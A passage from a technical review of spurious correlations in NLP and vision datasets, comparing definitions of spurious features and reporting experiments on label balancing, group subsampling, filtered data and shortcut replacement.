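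Gardner and colleagues themselves make one exception, in a grammar task where a model decides whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong to "spaghetti". They treated each verb-preposition pair as one feature and found that "have" with "of" nearly always has the same label. They do not count this as an artifact, because "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. This judgement is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of English and not on the label rate.

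### Correlations as default knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that many correlations are knowledge that readers need. By one estimate they cite, only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit, and readers fill in the rest with default assumptions. For example, someone who is asked who the president of the United States is will assume the question is about the present and the real world, although the answer would be different for 2019 or for the television series *The West Wing*.

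Common sense works in a similar way. People are usually happy when they receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. Both statements have exceptions, so a model that relied only on them would make mistakes. But to balance "gift", a dataset would need as many examples of disappointed recipients as happy ones, and a model trained only on those data would have no reason to expect one reaction over the other. Schwartz and Stanovsky think that a model should be able to fall back on the usual case when the context doesn't settle the matter, as people do, though they accept that this sometimes leads to errors, such as taking Istanbul for the capital of Turkey.

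Balancing single words may remove less of this knowledge than Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument suggests. They acknowledge that balancing a fact in general, such as who is president, can leave it intact in a particular context, such as the year 2022. A pretrained model has also already learned many defaults from other text. How much it forgets when trained on balanced data is an empirical question that their argument doesn't settle.

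The argument also doesn't justify keeping every correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves count the link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI as an artifact. A dataset builder would still need some way to tell this correlation from the "gift" one, because both appear in the data only as skewed label rates.

Schwartz and Stanovsky generally consider balancing undesirable, but they make an explicit exception for social bias. Text often links occupations with gender or race, and a model could use these links as defaults too. Preventing the model from learning them can reduce harm, especially in products such as machine translation or automated financial decisions, although Schwartz and Stanovsky still doubt that balancing can remove these links completely. The exception means that an acceptable default has to be harmless to use as well as usually right.

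### Alternatives to balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky's first alternative is to add richer contexts. A dataset builder would include enough negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor for the model to learn how context changes a word's meaning, instead of making "amazing" equally common in positive and negative reviews. A model that has seen "happy" only in positive texts should still understand "not happy". They recommend adding such contexts to pretraining data as well.

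Language models have since made such examples easier to write, as with the premises that GPT-5 mini edited in 2025. However, Feder, Keith and colleagues warn in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) that people asked to rewrite inference examples without negation may use another shortcut instead, and that automatic rewriting may do the same.

The second alternative is to let a model abstain or ask for more information. If it must always choose a label, even a weak clue can improve its guess. Schwartz and Stanovsky tested a review that says only that the film, to the writer's "great surprise", was not what they had expected. The review could be positive or negative. A RoBERTa-large model trained on film reviews called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for measuring each word's influence on the prediction all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top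 three words.

They offer this as a single example, not as evidence that the problem is common. It also shows a difficulty with their proposal, because a model that abstained only when its confidence was low would still have answered. Training on questions without an answer might help, but "unanswerable" then becomes another label that can have artifacts, as it did in MM-UPD but much less in the newer VAD-R.

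Schwartz and Stanovsky's third alternative is to stop fine-tuning on large datasets when models already score nearly as well as people. A model given only instructions and at most a few examples has less opportunity to learn the habits of a dataset's writers. They would put the effort into large test sets instead. They caution that a few examples can still contain artifacts, and that models also learn spurious correlations in pretraining.

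Using models without task-specific training has since become routine, with mixed results. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models this way and found that they did very well without the best-known clues, but seemed to rely on words like "not" when they had little other information. Large test sets have not solved the problem either, since Brown and colleagues found strong patterns in recent ones.

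### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Eisenstein's toy grammar shows why a builder can't tell which correlations are spurious by counting labels. Each sentence has a target, a verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". The verb and adjective determine the sentiment. The target has no effect on it, but writers may prefer one food to the other. A number α between −1 and 1 describes this preference:

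| Target | Probability with a positive opinion | Probability with a negative opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

As before, β₊ and β₋ are the shares of positive and negative sentences that have a plain verb such as "was". The others have a negated verb and the opposite adjective. If each target always has its own word, the rules give these label rates:

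p(positive | "pizza") = (1 + α)/2

p(positive | plain verb) = β₊ / (β₊ + β₋)

p(positive | positive adjective) = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

The next table shows what happens for several values.

| α | β₊ | β₋ | Positive share with "pizza" | With a plain verb | With a positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 69% |
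| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In all four rows, changing "pizza" to "sushi" does not change the sentiment, while adding a negation or replacing the adjective with its opposite reverses it. Yet in the first row, "pizza" is the only one of the three features correlated with the sentiment. In the second row, the only correlated feature is the adjective, which a reader would certainly use. Only the last row, with α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2, is fully balanced, and even there the verb and the adjective affect the label as much as in the other rows.

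Which correlations are spurious also depends on the task. If a model has to name the food instead of judging the opinion, "pizza" is the right evidence. When α is 0.5, "was delicious" also helps to predict pizza, even though the adjective phrase has no effect on the label in this task.

Eisenstein does not reject single-feature balance altogether. The preference for pizza could easily disappear or reverse among other reviewers, and a model that has learned it would then make mistakes. A skewed label rate is therefore a reason to look at a feature, but Eisenstein suggests concentrating on features that have a skewed label rate and can also be changed without changing the label. The names of actors in film reviews are a likely example, because they can be correlated with a positive review but shouldn't determine one.

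To apply the second condition, a dataset builder needs to know something about the task. Feder and colleagues, who include Eisenstein, give the example of a model that diagnoses patients from written records. Hospitals differ in how often they see a disease and in how their doctors write, so formatting can predict the diagnosis without being evidence of the disease. In product reviews, the word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. Its correlation with negative reviews therefore varies across products, but Feder and colleagues do not call it spurious, because the word does affect the label.

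This knowledge is not always available, though checking a label rate does not require it. The numbers in a pretrained model's embeddings have no names, so nobody can say whether the label should change when one of them does. Even with ordinary words, it can be unclear what to change. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on what counts as part of the dialect.

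The causal test also doesn't explain why researchers worry more about negation than about adjectives. Both affect the sentiment in the toy grammar, and Eisenstein concedes that neither the causal test nor single-feature balance distinguishes them.

### Irrelevant and necessary features

Negation is easier to classify if we ask whether it is needed for the label and whether it is enough. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He define a probability for each. Let x_i be a feature and x_−i the rest of the example. Y(X_i = x_i) is the label the example would have if we gave it the feature, and Y(X_i ≠ x_i) is the label it would have if we put something else in the feature's place.

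Probability of necessity = p(Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y = y)

Probability of sufficiency = p(Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y ≠ y)

Necessity is the probability that the label changes when we take an example with the feature and label y and replace the feature. Sufficiency is the probability that the label becomes y when we take an example with neither and add the feature. We average both over contexts to get one necessity value and one sufficiency value for each combination of feature and label.

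A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so it is an irrelevant feature. The word "not" is a necessary feature for contradiction, because removing it often changes the label but adding it does not reliably produce a contradiction. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review will probably make it positive, so that sentence has high sufficiency.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that this makes almost every feature in language somewhat spurious, because context can nearly always change its effect. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, they don't conclude that a model should ignore such features. In their view, a model should use "not" but should not predict contradiction whenever the word appears. Similarly, for images, *Spawrious* (2023) treats a background feature as harmful if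 it can trigger a prediction when the object is absent.

To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. Overlap matters because changing a shared word usually changes the meaning. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor". With 20 examples, an estimate of 0.8 has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so punctuation is clearly lower than the other two, but the difference between negation and overlap could be due to chance.

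They then used RoBERTa-large and MultiNLI to test whether balancing works differently for the two types of feature. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some hypotheses. The necessary feature was word overlap, and they compared pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise with pairs in which less than 20% do. They made the labels equally frequent within each group, trained a model on one group, and tested it on both.

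Performance carried over well between examples with and without "!!", but not between pairs with high and low overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. Joshi and colleagues think the two groups of pairs require different knowledge. A model may need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" for a high-overlap pair, and that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap one.

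This result shows that balancing the labels does not make the two groups equally difficult or teach the model what it needs for the other group. It does not show how well a model would do after training on both balanced groups, which a dataset builder would normally want to know. The comparison is also uneven, since adding "!!" changes nothing else in an example, while high- and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways.

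The next experiment removed the features from the model's internal representation instead. The method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to detect a feature, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy had fallen sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, the examples most affected. Removing the punctuation feature had little effect on accuracy.

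We would expect this if the model needs overlap to do the task. But if each round removes one direction, 300 rounds remove nearly a third of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, which may also have removed other useful information. For negation, average accuracy held up for much longer before suddenly falling.

Finally, Joshi and colleagues tested whether balancing makes a feature harder to extract from the representation. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect each feature. They also measured compression, or how much the representation shortens a description of which examples have the feature. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

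| Feature | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, balanced by subsampling | Compression, ordinary training | Compression, balanced by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 90.5% | 91.5% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Negation | 86.7% | 87.8% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Added "!!" | 100.0% | 97.7% | 47.6 | 10.2 |

After balancing, overlap and negation were as easy to extract as before. This doesn't necessarily mean that balancing failed, because a model that has learned to interpret "not good" still has to represent "not". Balancing made the punctuation, an irrelevant feature, harder to extract, but the probe still found it almost every time.

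It is also harder to test whether a model misuses a necessary feature. We can replace a director's name with another name and see whether the prediction changes. But if we replace "not", the correct answer may change too, so we have to keep the word and change its context, and the result then depends on which contexts we choose. Joshi and colleagues showed this with two sets of high-overlap examples, one from MultiNLI and one from HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues built to expose reliance on overlap.

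| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on overlap in HANS but only slightly in MultiNLI. Many of the HANS examples without entailment require understanding the passive voice or words like "probably", in constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. The model's low score may therefore come partly from unfamiliar grammar. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories help interpret such results but do not show how to train a better model.

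### Disagreements about definitions and about facts

Much of this dispute is about definitions, and no experiment could show which one is correct. The word "not" is an example. Everyone agrees that it often affects whether two sentences contradict each other, but does not determine this alone. Gardner and colleagues would call its correlation with contradiction spurious, while Schwartz and Stanovsky say it might count as genuine. By Eisenstein's causal test it is not spurious, because changing the word can change the label. For Joshi and colleagues it is both spurious and necessary. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021) sorts features by whether replacing them would probably change the label, so "not" would be causal and therefore not spurious.

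Feder and colleagues say that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Joshi and colleagues disagree, and think the correlation comes partly from the workers' habits and partly from what negation means. Researchers could investigate this factual disagreement by collecting sentence pairs that weren't written for the task and counting how often those with and without "not" are contradictions. If contradictions were no more common with "not" than without it, balancing the word would bring a dataset closer to ordinary use. If they were more common, exact balance would remove a real regularity along with the artifact.

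In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) tested whether a model does better if it ignores a correlated feature or gives it the right weight. They used ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews, which can mislead a model if the rest of the review is clearly negative but help if the text is ambiguous. They estimated how much a feature changes the label on average when everything else stays the same. They then added copies of the training examples with the feature inserted or removed, and chose the copies' labels to match the estimated effect. For comparison, they also set the effect to zero.

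The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on film reviews with ratings and on online comments. For the comments, the feature was the word "kill" and the label was whether the comment was toxic. The group average weights the four combinations of feature and label equally, so exceptions to the correlation count as much as typical cases.

| Training | Comments, overall | Comments, group average | Reviews, overall | Reviews, group average |
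|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Estimated effect | 79.7 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| Zero effect | 78.9 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Feature deleted from the text | 78.4 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 76.8 |

On the comments, the estimated effect gave better results than zero effect by less than one point, though Bansal and Sharma call zero effect "substantially worse". On the reviews, the two had about the same overall accuracy, but zero effect was nearly five points better on the group average. Deleting the ratings raised that average much further but lowered overall accuracy by ten points. The best choice therefore depends on how much the exceptions matter to the person using the model, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

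Biased labels can also make an estimated effect wrong. In the comments dataset, 58% of the examples with "guys" were toxic, but Bansal and Sharma estimated that the word itself had almost no effect. For "gay", the share was 66% and the estimated effect was 22 percentage points, more than for "racist". They suggest that the annotators may have been biased against comments that mention gay people. If so, a model trained to match the estimate would learn that prejudice. Their method therefore lets the model's builder set an effect to zero for fairness, whatever the estimate.

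## What balancing achieves in tests and in training

People can measure the effect of removing a correlation even if they disagree about which ones to remove. Balancing a clue in a test shows whether a model was relying on it. Balancing during training has usually helped with the clue the dataset builder targeted, though how much it helped has varied widely.

### A test with its clues balanced

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. The model has to choose the right warrant. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The alternative, that they all do, would undermine the argument.

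*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the task and reported one experiment in which neural models did no better than chance. It concluded that a model could not solve the task just by looking at which words or phrases occur. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found that BERT could score well this way. Its best run scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% that people without training achieved, and a version that received only the two warrants reached 71.2%.

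One clue was the word "not". In 64% of the examples, only one of the two warrants contains it, and that warrant is the right one 61% of the time. In the test set, that warrant is right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other clues. Niven and Kao found weaker clues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

The balanced dataset adds a copy of every example with the claim negated and the other warrant as the right answer. For instance, if the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Every pair of warrants then occurs twice, with opposite answers, so a model that ignores the claim must get one copy right and the other wrong. This balances not only single features but also every combination of words in the reason and the warrants.

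They trained BERT 20 times on the original data and tested it on both versions. (One of their table captions mentions a balanced training set, but the text describes training on the original data.) The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What BERT received | Original test, median run | Original test, best run | Balanced test, median run | Balanced test, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
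| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

Models that did not see the claim had to score about 50% on the balanced test, so only the first and last rows are informative. In its best run with the full input, BERT scored 3.3 points above chance, so the pairs it got entirely right outnumbered those it got entirely wrong by about 7% of all pairs. BERT therefore rarely changed its answer correctly when the claim changed, whereas anyone who understood the argument would have done so.

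Niven and Kao also argue that clues account for all of the original 77%. Adding the reason to the warrants raises the best score by about four points, and adding the claim instead raises it by two. Together, these gains equal the six-point gap between the best warrants-only score and 77%. This argument is weaker, because gains from separate models need not add up. In the median run, adding the reason or the claim lowered the score, probably because many runs failed to train.

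The balanced data worked well as a test, but not as a training set. Niven and Kao report in a footnote that models trained on the balanced data scored above chance by using patterns that hold between claims and warrants. They don't list the patterns, but their Google example suggests one: the right warrant contains "not" when, and only when, the claim does. A "not" in the claim or the warrant doesn't predict the answer by itself, but a model can choose correctly by picking the warrant that matches the claim.

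### Filtered and generated training data

Wu and colleagues tested whether training on their z-filtered data makes a better classifier. They used SNLI-hard, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and HANS, where word overlap is misleading. They trained BERT-base on versions of SNLI for the SNLI tests and on versions of MultiNLI for HANS. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

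| Training data | Examples in SNLI version | SNLI | SNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,367 | 90.45 | 80.34 | 54.36 |
| Original, plus filtered generated examples | 1,142,475 | 90.67 | 81.78 | 62.57 |
| Filtered original, plus filtered generated examples | 927,906 | 88.08 | 82.82 | 67.69 |

With both parts filtered, accuracy rose by about 2.5 points on SNLI-hard and 13.3 points on HANS, but fell by 2.4 points on the full SNLI test set. The accuracy of Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier implies that SNLI-hard makes up about a third of that test set. If so, accuracy on the rest fell from about 95% to 91%. Some of this loss is intended, because after balancing the shortcuts no longer help on the easy examples. Mistakes in the generated examples may also have contributed.

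Not all of the improvement is due to balancing, because the new datasets are also larger and contain text written by GPT-2. Comparing the last two rows helps separate these effects, since both datasets contain generated examples. Filtering the original part raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by another point even though it made the dataset smaller. The two versions of MultiNLI were almost exactly the same size, and filtering the original part added five points on HANS. However, HANS scores varied so much between runs that this difference could be due to chance.

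Wu and colleagues also tried product-of-experts training, which leaves the data unchanged. It combines the main model's predictions with those of a hypothesis-only model, so the main model gains little from learning to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. With the original SNLI, this method scored 82.92% on SNLI-hard, about the same as the filtered data, and its score on SNLI as a whole barely fell (90.25%). Using it with the filtered data raised the SNLI-hard score to 84.48%. The improvement on SNLI-hard therefore did not require balancing, although balancing did better on HANS, where product-of-experts training on the original data scored 63.40%.

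Larger models gained less. The next table covers five difficult tests: SNLI-hard, the two halves of a similar set for MultiNLI, HANS, and a collection of adversarial examples.

| Model | HANS, original data | HANS, new data | Average gain, all five tests | Average gain without HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 71.17 | 76.15 | 2.30 | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.74 | 78.65 | 1.23 | 0.8 |
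| ALBERT-xxlarge | 76.32 | 79.05 | 1.13 | 0.7 |

For every test except SNLI-hard, these models trained on the version of MultiNLI that keeps the original examples unfiltered. Most of these results therefore show the effect of adding filtered examples to a biased dataset. When both were trained on the original data, RoBERTa-base scored about 17 points higher on HANS than BERT-base, so a better pretrained model helped more than balancing did.

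These models are now old. The recent language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did very well on inference without task-specific training. Rebalancing SNLI or MultiNLI probably helps such models even less.

### Balancing groups when the attribute is known

If a dataset builder knows which feature is unwanted and has recorded it for every example, the simplest approach is to balance that feature alone. Researchers call such a feature an attribute, and they call each combination of a label and an attribute value a group. When all groups are the same size, the attribute satisfies single-feature balance. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

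Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared balancing with more complicated methods on four datasets:

- CelebA: is the person blond? The attribute is gender.
- Waterbirds: is the bird a land or a water species? The attribute is the background.
- MultiNLI: the attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing".
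- CivilComments: is an online comment toxic? The attribute is whether it mentions an identity such as a religion.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO, the best of the complicated methods, continually shifts weight during training toward the groups with the highest loss. The last column, calculated from Idrissi and colleagues' counts, gives the share of the training data left when every group is cut to the size of the smallest.

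| Dataset | Ordinary training | Labels reweighted | Groups reweighted | Groups subsampled | Group DRO | Data left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 | 3.4% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 | 4.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 4.4% |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 18.9% |

Subsampling the groups raised worst-group accuracy on every dataset, although it discarded more than 95% of the examples in three of them. On CivilComments, over half of the gain came from balancing the labels, which doesn't require knowing the attribute. MultiNLI's labels were already balanced, so reweighting them made almost no difference.

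Balancing the groups in MultiNLI also helped very little, while group DRO gained ten points. Idrissi and colleagues counted negation words in only about 7% of the examples. A classifier has to learn much more than this clue, and subsampling removes most of the examples it could learn from. Group DRO can reduce the model's reliance on the clue without discarding data.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data until all groups are the same size can lower the error in the worst group, if extreme values are common enough in the data. The proof covers linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two labels, so their boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Idrissi and colleagues note that reweighting does not move this boundary, because the same examples remain closest to it.

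Random subsampling does not distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones within a group. Newer pruning methods try to choose which examples to remove. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) take this approach in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses memorisation to guide the choice.

Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, so their results depend on knowing the attribute even for methods that ignore it in training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the mean score over the four datasets fell by 10.4 points for subsampled groups, 17.2 for reweighted groups and 15.6 for ordinary training. Subsampling still scored highest, at about 68% instead of 79%.

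LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, examined how balancing only the labels can fail when a builder doesn't know the attribute. They trained models for much longer than usual, without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, showing the rarer label more often or giving it more weight raised worst-group accuracy at first, but that accuracy later fell sharply to no better than without balancing.

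The researchers think the models memorised the smallest group, blond men. CelebA has 5.7 times as many photographs of people who aren't blond as of people who are, so a model trained on balanced labels sees each photograph of a blond person 5.7 times as often as each of the others. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men, and a network can memorise these without learning to recognise blond hair on men in general.

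Removing examples with the more common label avoids this repetition, but it can shrink a group that is already small. Waterbirds has 3,682 photographs of land species, of which only 184 have a water background. (The two kinds of bird are swapped in Idrissi and colleagues' table.) Cutting the land species to 1,113 photographs, to match the water species, leaves about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, the people who aren't blond are split fairly evenly between men and women, so removing some of them did not cause this harm and worked better than the other methods.

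LaBonte and colleagues got the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by removing examples of the more common label until the labels were in a ratio of 2:1 or 3:1, then showing the rarer label more often to make up the difference. They also found that larger pretrained models usually had higher worst-group accuracy if the labels were balanced in a suitable way. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or even did worse. Their largest model had only 101 million parameters, so this trend may not hold for current models.

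### When another shortcut takes over

Worst-group accuracy measures reliance on one attribute, so it can rise while a model starts to rely on something else. For example, suppose the background matches the kind of bird in 90% of the training photographs, and a watermark matches it in 80%, independently of the background. A classifier that uses only these two clues is most accurate if it follows the background whenever they disagree, so the watermark never affects its answer.

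If the builder then balances the background, the classifier's answers all depend on the watermark. On new photographs with the usual backgrounds but random watermarks, the original classifier would still be right 90% of the time, while the one trained on balanced data would be right only half the time. Real networks also use the bird itself, so the effect would normally be less extreme.

According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) found this effect in trained image models, where methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* links the problem to methods that edit images or text to change a suspected shortcut, since any collection of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. Niven and Kao's footnote describes a similar problem in text, where balancing the warrants left a pattern between warrants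 and claims for models to learn.

Schrouff and colleagues also trained a network on the handwritten digits with balanced colour and an informative green cross, adding a penalty that discouraged its predictions from depending on colour among examples with the same label. Accuracy held up on the balanced training distribution, but accuracy in the worst group fell to chance on test images where the cross was uninformative. They suspect that discouraging the use of colour led the network to rely on the cross alone.

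One shortcut doesn't always simply replace another. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves this for further study. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that most evaluations check only whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts, not whether it uses features relevant to the task, so they can miss a shortcut that replaces one of them.

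### Conditions under which balancing works

Schrouff and colleagues state their two conditions for successful balancing in terms of the balanced data, but they also give a version for the data before balancing. Let y be the label, z the unwanted factor, c the part of the input related only to the label, and r the rest of the input. Balancing works if

p(c | y, z) = p(c | y)

p(r | z, y, c) = p(r | z)

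In the bird photographs, the first condition means that land birds look the same on land and on water. The second means that among photographs with the same type of background, land or water, the details of the background are unrelated to the bird. The green cross violates the second condition because it is a further clue to the label. A colour that depends on both the label and the unwanted factor also violates it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work when they do not hold.

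The first condition usually holds when the label determines the input, as when a bird's species determines what it looks like, but usually fails when the input determines the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful. Suppose two websites each have 500 reviews, half of them clear and half vague, and readers on site A rate reviews more generously than readers on site B. A builder wants a model to judge the text and ignore the site, so they reweight the reviews until helpful ones make up half of each site's total.

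| Site | Text | Reviews before | Helpful before | Total weight after | Helpful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clear | 250 | 90% | 202 | 79% |
| A | Vague | 250 | 50% | 298 | 30% |
| B | Clear | 250 | 50% | 298 | 70% |
| B | Vague | 250 | 10% | 202 | 21% |

The site no longer predicts the label by itself, but it still does in combination with the text. Among clear reviews, 79% are helpful on site A and 70% on site B, a much smaller gap than the original 40 points. Balancing has also created a new correlation between site and clarity, since clear reviews now make up 40% of the weight on site A and 60% on site B.

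Schrouff and colleagues tested a task of this kind with Amazon reviews. They added an artificial factor to each review by changing common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". The table gives BERT's accuracy as a percentage.

| Training data | Data like the training set | Data where the factor is unrelated to the label | Worst group in the unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
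| Labels and factor balanced together | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |

Balancing made the model much more consistent and raised its worst group's score by about 31 points to 58%, which is still low for a task with two labels. Training on the original data with a penalty that kept the predictions independent of the factor also made the model consistent, with better accuracy.

Using both methods was worse than using the penalty alone. In the example with two websites, clarity is initially unrelated to the site, so a model can use it without incurring the penalty. Balancing makes clarity correlated with the site, so the penalty then discourages the model from using it. For tasks where the label determines the input, combining the methods did no harm in the simplest case and greatly improved performance on the worst group when the colour depended on both the label and the factor.

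The conditions describe only the data, but a network also has to learn a representation that lets it separate the task from the unwanted factor. On CelebA, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy on the balanced data from 67% to 73% and overall accuracy from 84% to 87%, so most of the gap between them remained. Schrouff and colleagues therefore think the main cause was something else, probably another factor that nobody had balanced.

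### Pretraining and recent language models

The experiments described so far balanced the data for one task, usually after a model had learned from much larger datasets. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced the pretraining data. They trained more than 150 models to match images to captions, each on a billion image-caption pairs. They trained some models on balanced data throughout and switched others between the original and balanced data partway through.

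Balancing reduced both the models' general preference for one gender and their association of gender with occupation. The general preference depended mostly on the data a model saw last, even if this was only the final 10% of training. The association with occupation instead changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last.

A short period of balanced training at the end can therefore correct how often a model favours one gender, but it does much less to change what the model associates with each. Fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data may likewise do little to remove a spurious correlation, because that is also an association of this kind. However, the evidence comes from one kind of model and one attribute. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is not enough to make a model behave fairly in later use.

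Balancing tended to improve image classification but made the models worse at finding the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute this to a change in the proportion of images and captions that involve people. With better-filtered data and a newer training method, balancing no longer made the models worse at this matching. The share of images for which the right caption was among the model's top five rose from 86% to 87%, and classification accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77% to 77.5%.

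Some recent work on language models tries to prevent new spurious correlations during fine-tuning instead of balancing the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) splits a prediction into two steps, estimating the events in a problem and intervening on them. On tests of causal and logical reasoning, three-billion-parameter models trained this way on only 100 examples outperformed both models with ordinary fine-tuning and larger models. These tasks are formal, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

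Fine-tuning data can also be skewed in ways that a builder couldn't find with a word list. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee and O'Riordan (2026) fine-tuned a language model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and the model's answers on unrelated topics also shifted politically. To balance the data, a builder would first have to consider that a dataset about money might be politically skewed, and then label every post.

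Gilligan-Lee and O'Riordan prove that, under certain assumptions, such a hidden factor can be identified from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, without any labels for the factor. Their method then blocks new reliance on the factor during training but keeps what the pretrained model had already learned about it. The model may need this information, just as it needs a feature such as "not". For example, it may have to represent political views to interpret a text, even if those views should not affect its financial advice.
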